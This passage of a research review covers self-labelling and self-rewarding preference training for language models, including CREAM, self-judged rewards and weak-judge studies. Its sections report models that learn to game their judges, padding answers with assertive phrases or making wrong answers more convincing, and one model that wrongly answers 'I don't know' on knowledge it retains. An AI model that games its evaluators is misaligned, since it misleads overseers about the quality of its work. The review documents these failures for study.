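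The proposed remedy takes the rejected response from the original model whenever that model's worst response scores lower than the current model's worst. This change alone raised the final win rate from 19.7% to 29.1%. A fuller version, which also takes chosen responses from a model trained one step ahead, reached 29.4% in two rounds. Length does not explain the whole improvement, since the length-corrected win rate also rose, from 19.9% to 27.9%. But GPT-4o judged all these comparisons, and gains were much smaller on tests scored against answer keys. Accuracy on GSM8K was 53.0% before self-labelling, 55.0% with the ordinary method and 56.3% with the fuller version.

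### Errors that accumulate

Labels can also be wrong, and a model trained on wrong labels then produces the next set. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size graded responses poorly when asked, and training on their grades made them worse from the first round. The researchers therefore ranked five responses to each prompt by the implicit reward from DPO, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked.

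To measure how far to trust these labels, CREAM compares the current model's ranking of the responses with the previous round's. Five responses make ten pairs, so if both models put seven of the pairs in the same order, the consistency rate for that prompt is 0.7. CREAM averages this rate over all prompts to get C. In the cross-entropy loss, it then gives the chosen response a weight of C and the rejected one 1 − C, instead of 1 and 0. This loss is lowest when the model prefers the chosen response with probability C, so the model is no longer trained towards certainty when the rankings are inconsistent. The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on five tests with answer keys.

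| Self-labelling rounds | Plain method | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Without the correction, Llama 3 gained less than one percentage point and then lost more than twelve. The weaker Llama 2 fell from 49.4% to 40.1% after two rounds of the plain method, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. Labels from an external reward model, made with the help of the tests' answers, raised it to 59.4%. The same external labels brought Llama 3 to 82.1% after two rounds, slightly below CREAM, so the model that started out better needed external labels less.

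It is less clear why CREAM works. In its first round C averaged only 0.39, so the loss gave slightly more weight to the reversed labels, yet accuracy rose by 1.5 points. More accurate labels therefore probably don't explain all of the gain. The method also can't detect an error that the current and previous models share.

### Wrong answers that pass

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K by asking the model itself "Is the answer correct?" and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using a judge that changed with the policy, so the gain did not depend on the judge improving.

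With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the questions largely prevented it.

Self-labelling can also fail without any initial improvement. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, made Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K questions in a format that left no room for reasoning, then trained it with DPO on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted as correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at about 20%. In a control run that used the answer key to pick the preferred responses, accuracy rose by three points and the model did not become more lenient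 as a judge. The failure therefore came from the false verdicts rather than from DPO itself.

Zhou then had other models judge the wrong answers from before and after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

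The errors had become more convincing to all of these other models, even though none had taken part in the training. This weakens any result based only on a language model's judgement, including the win rates above.

How far the verdicts can drift from the truth depends on how often the policy is wrong:

share accepted − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) · share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy · share of right answers rejected.

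The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so at 20% accuracy it can reach 80 percentage points. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 84% before self-labelling, and the gap afterwards was only 9 points.

The judge could solve about 93% of the wrongly answered problems by itself. Yet it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to rework each problem before giving a verdict. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Using this second procedure as the training reward prevented the drift.

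### Whether the judge's accuracy is a ceiling

A model can improve on labels from a judge that knows no more than it does, because self-labelling can make its usual answers more reliable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse the simplest case, where the reward for a response is the logarithm of its current probability. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal update is

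new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/λ).

With λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one answer 50% of the time, another 40% and a third 10%. The most common answer is right on 70% of questions, and the second most common is right on the other 30%.

| Rounds | Right answer given, first group | Second group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
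| 0 | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 53% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 58% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | 64% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy rises by 23 points, although the model received no outside information. But sampling the original model many times and taking the most common answer would have given 70% at the start. The model has also become certain of its errors in the second group. Fu and colleagues prove that repeated rounds make up for a starting model's low confidence. However, they count a round as a success on a question if the model gives more than half its probability to its own most likely response, even if that response is wrong, so their result guarantees confidence but not correctness.

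Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested how much a judge's knowledge adds. In 814 runs, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One of their rewards used neither labels nor a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the model before this training, and if at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, models trained this way scored 0.2 points lower than models trained with the answer key (95% interval: 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). A score of 100 means every answer is right, and "I don't know" earns half credit.

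Answers were scored using the answer key and an audit by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit and agreed with 93% of it. The method still needs some true answers to set the threshold. For one model on one dataset, answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, and a threshold of 20 lowered performance by 3.4 points.

More accurate judges did help. Training with Sonnet as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than training with the model's own vote, and training with a judge that could see the reference answer scored 3.1 higher. Wang, Wang and colleagues similarly found that a dedicated judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as the model judging itself, and one with 13 billion did clearly better. Accuracy also gives some protection against exploitation. Across twelve combinations of judge and policy, *Who Sets the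 Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.69 between a judge's accuracy and how badly the policy exploits it, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

A judge can also be weaker than the model it trains. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes earlier work by Tao and Li, who fine-tuned a weak model on human comparisons, had it label new pairs, and trained a stronger model on them. The results sometimes matched or beat those from human labels. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) finds that a weak model fine-tuned for the task can give better feedback than GPT-4 given only a prompt. These weak judges had learned from people, so their success does not show that outside labels are unnecessary.

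Overall accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, accepting a wrong answer mostly affected that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Mistakes concentrated on one kind of question affected new questions much more. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 such capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. The model had not lost this information, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked that reply.

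To confirm the cause, they took the same judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. The loss would not have shown in Llama's accuracy or its overall rate of "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges at the strict setting didn't prevent the loss, because most of them doubted the same answers.
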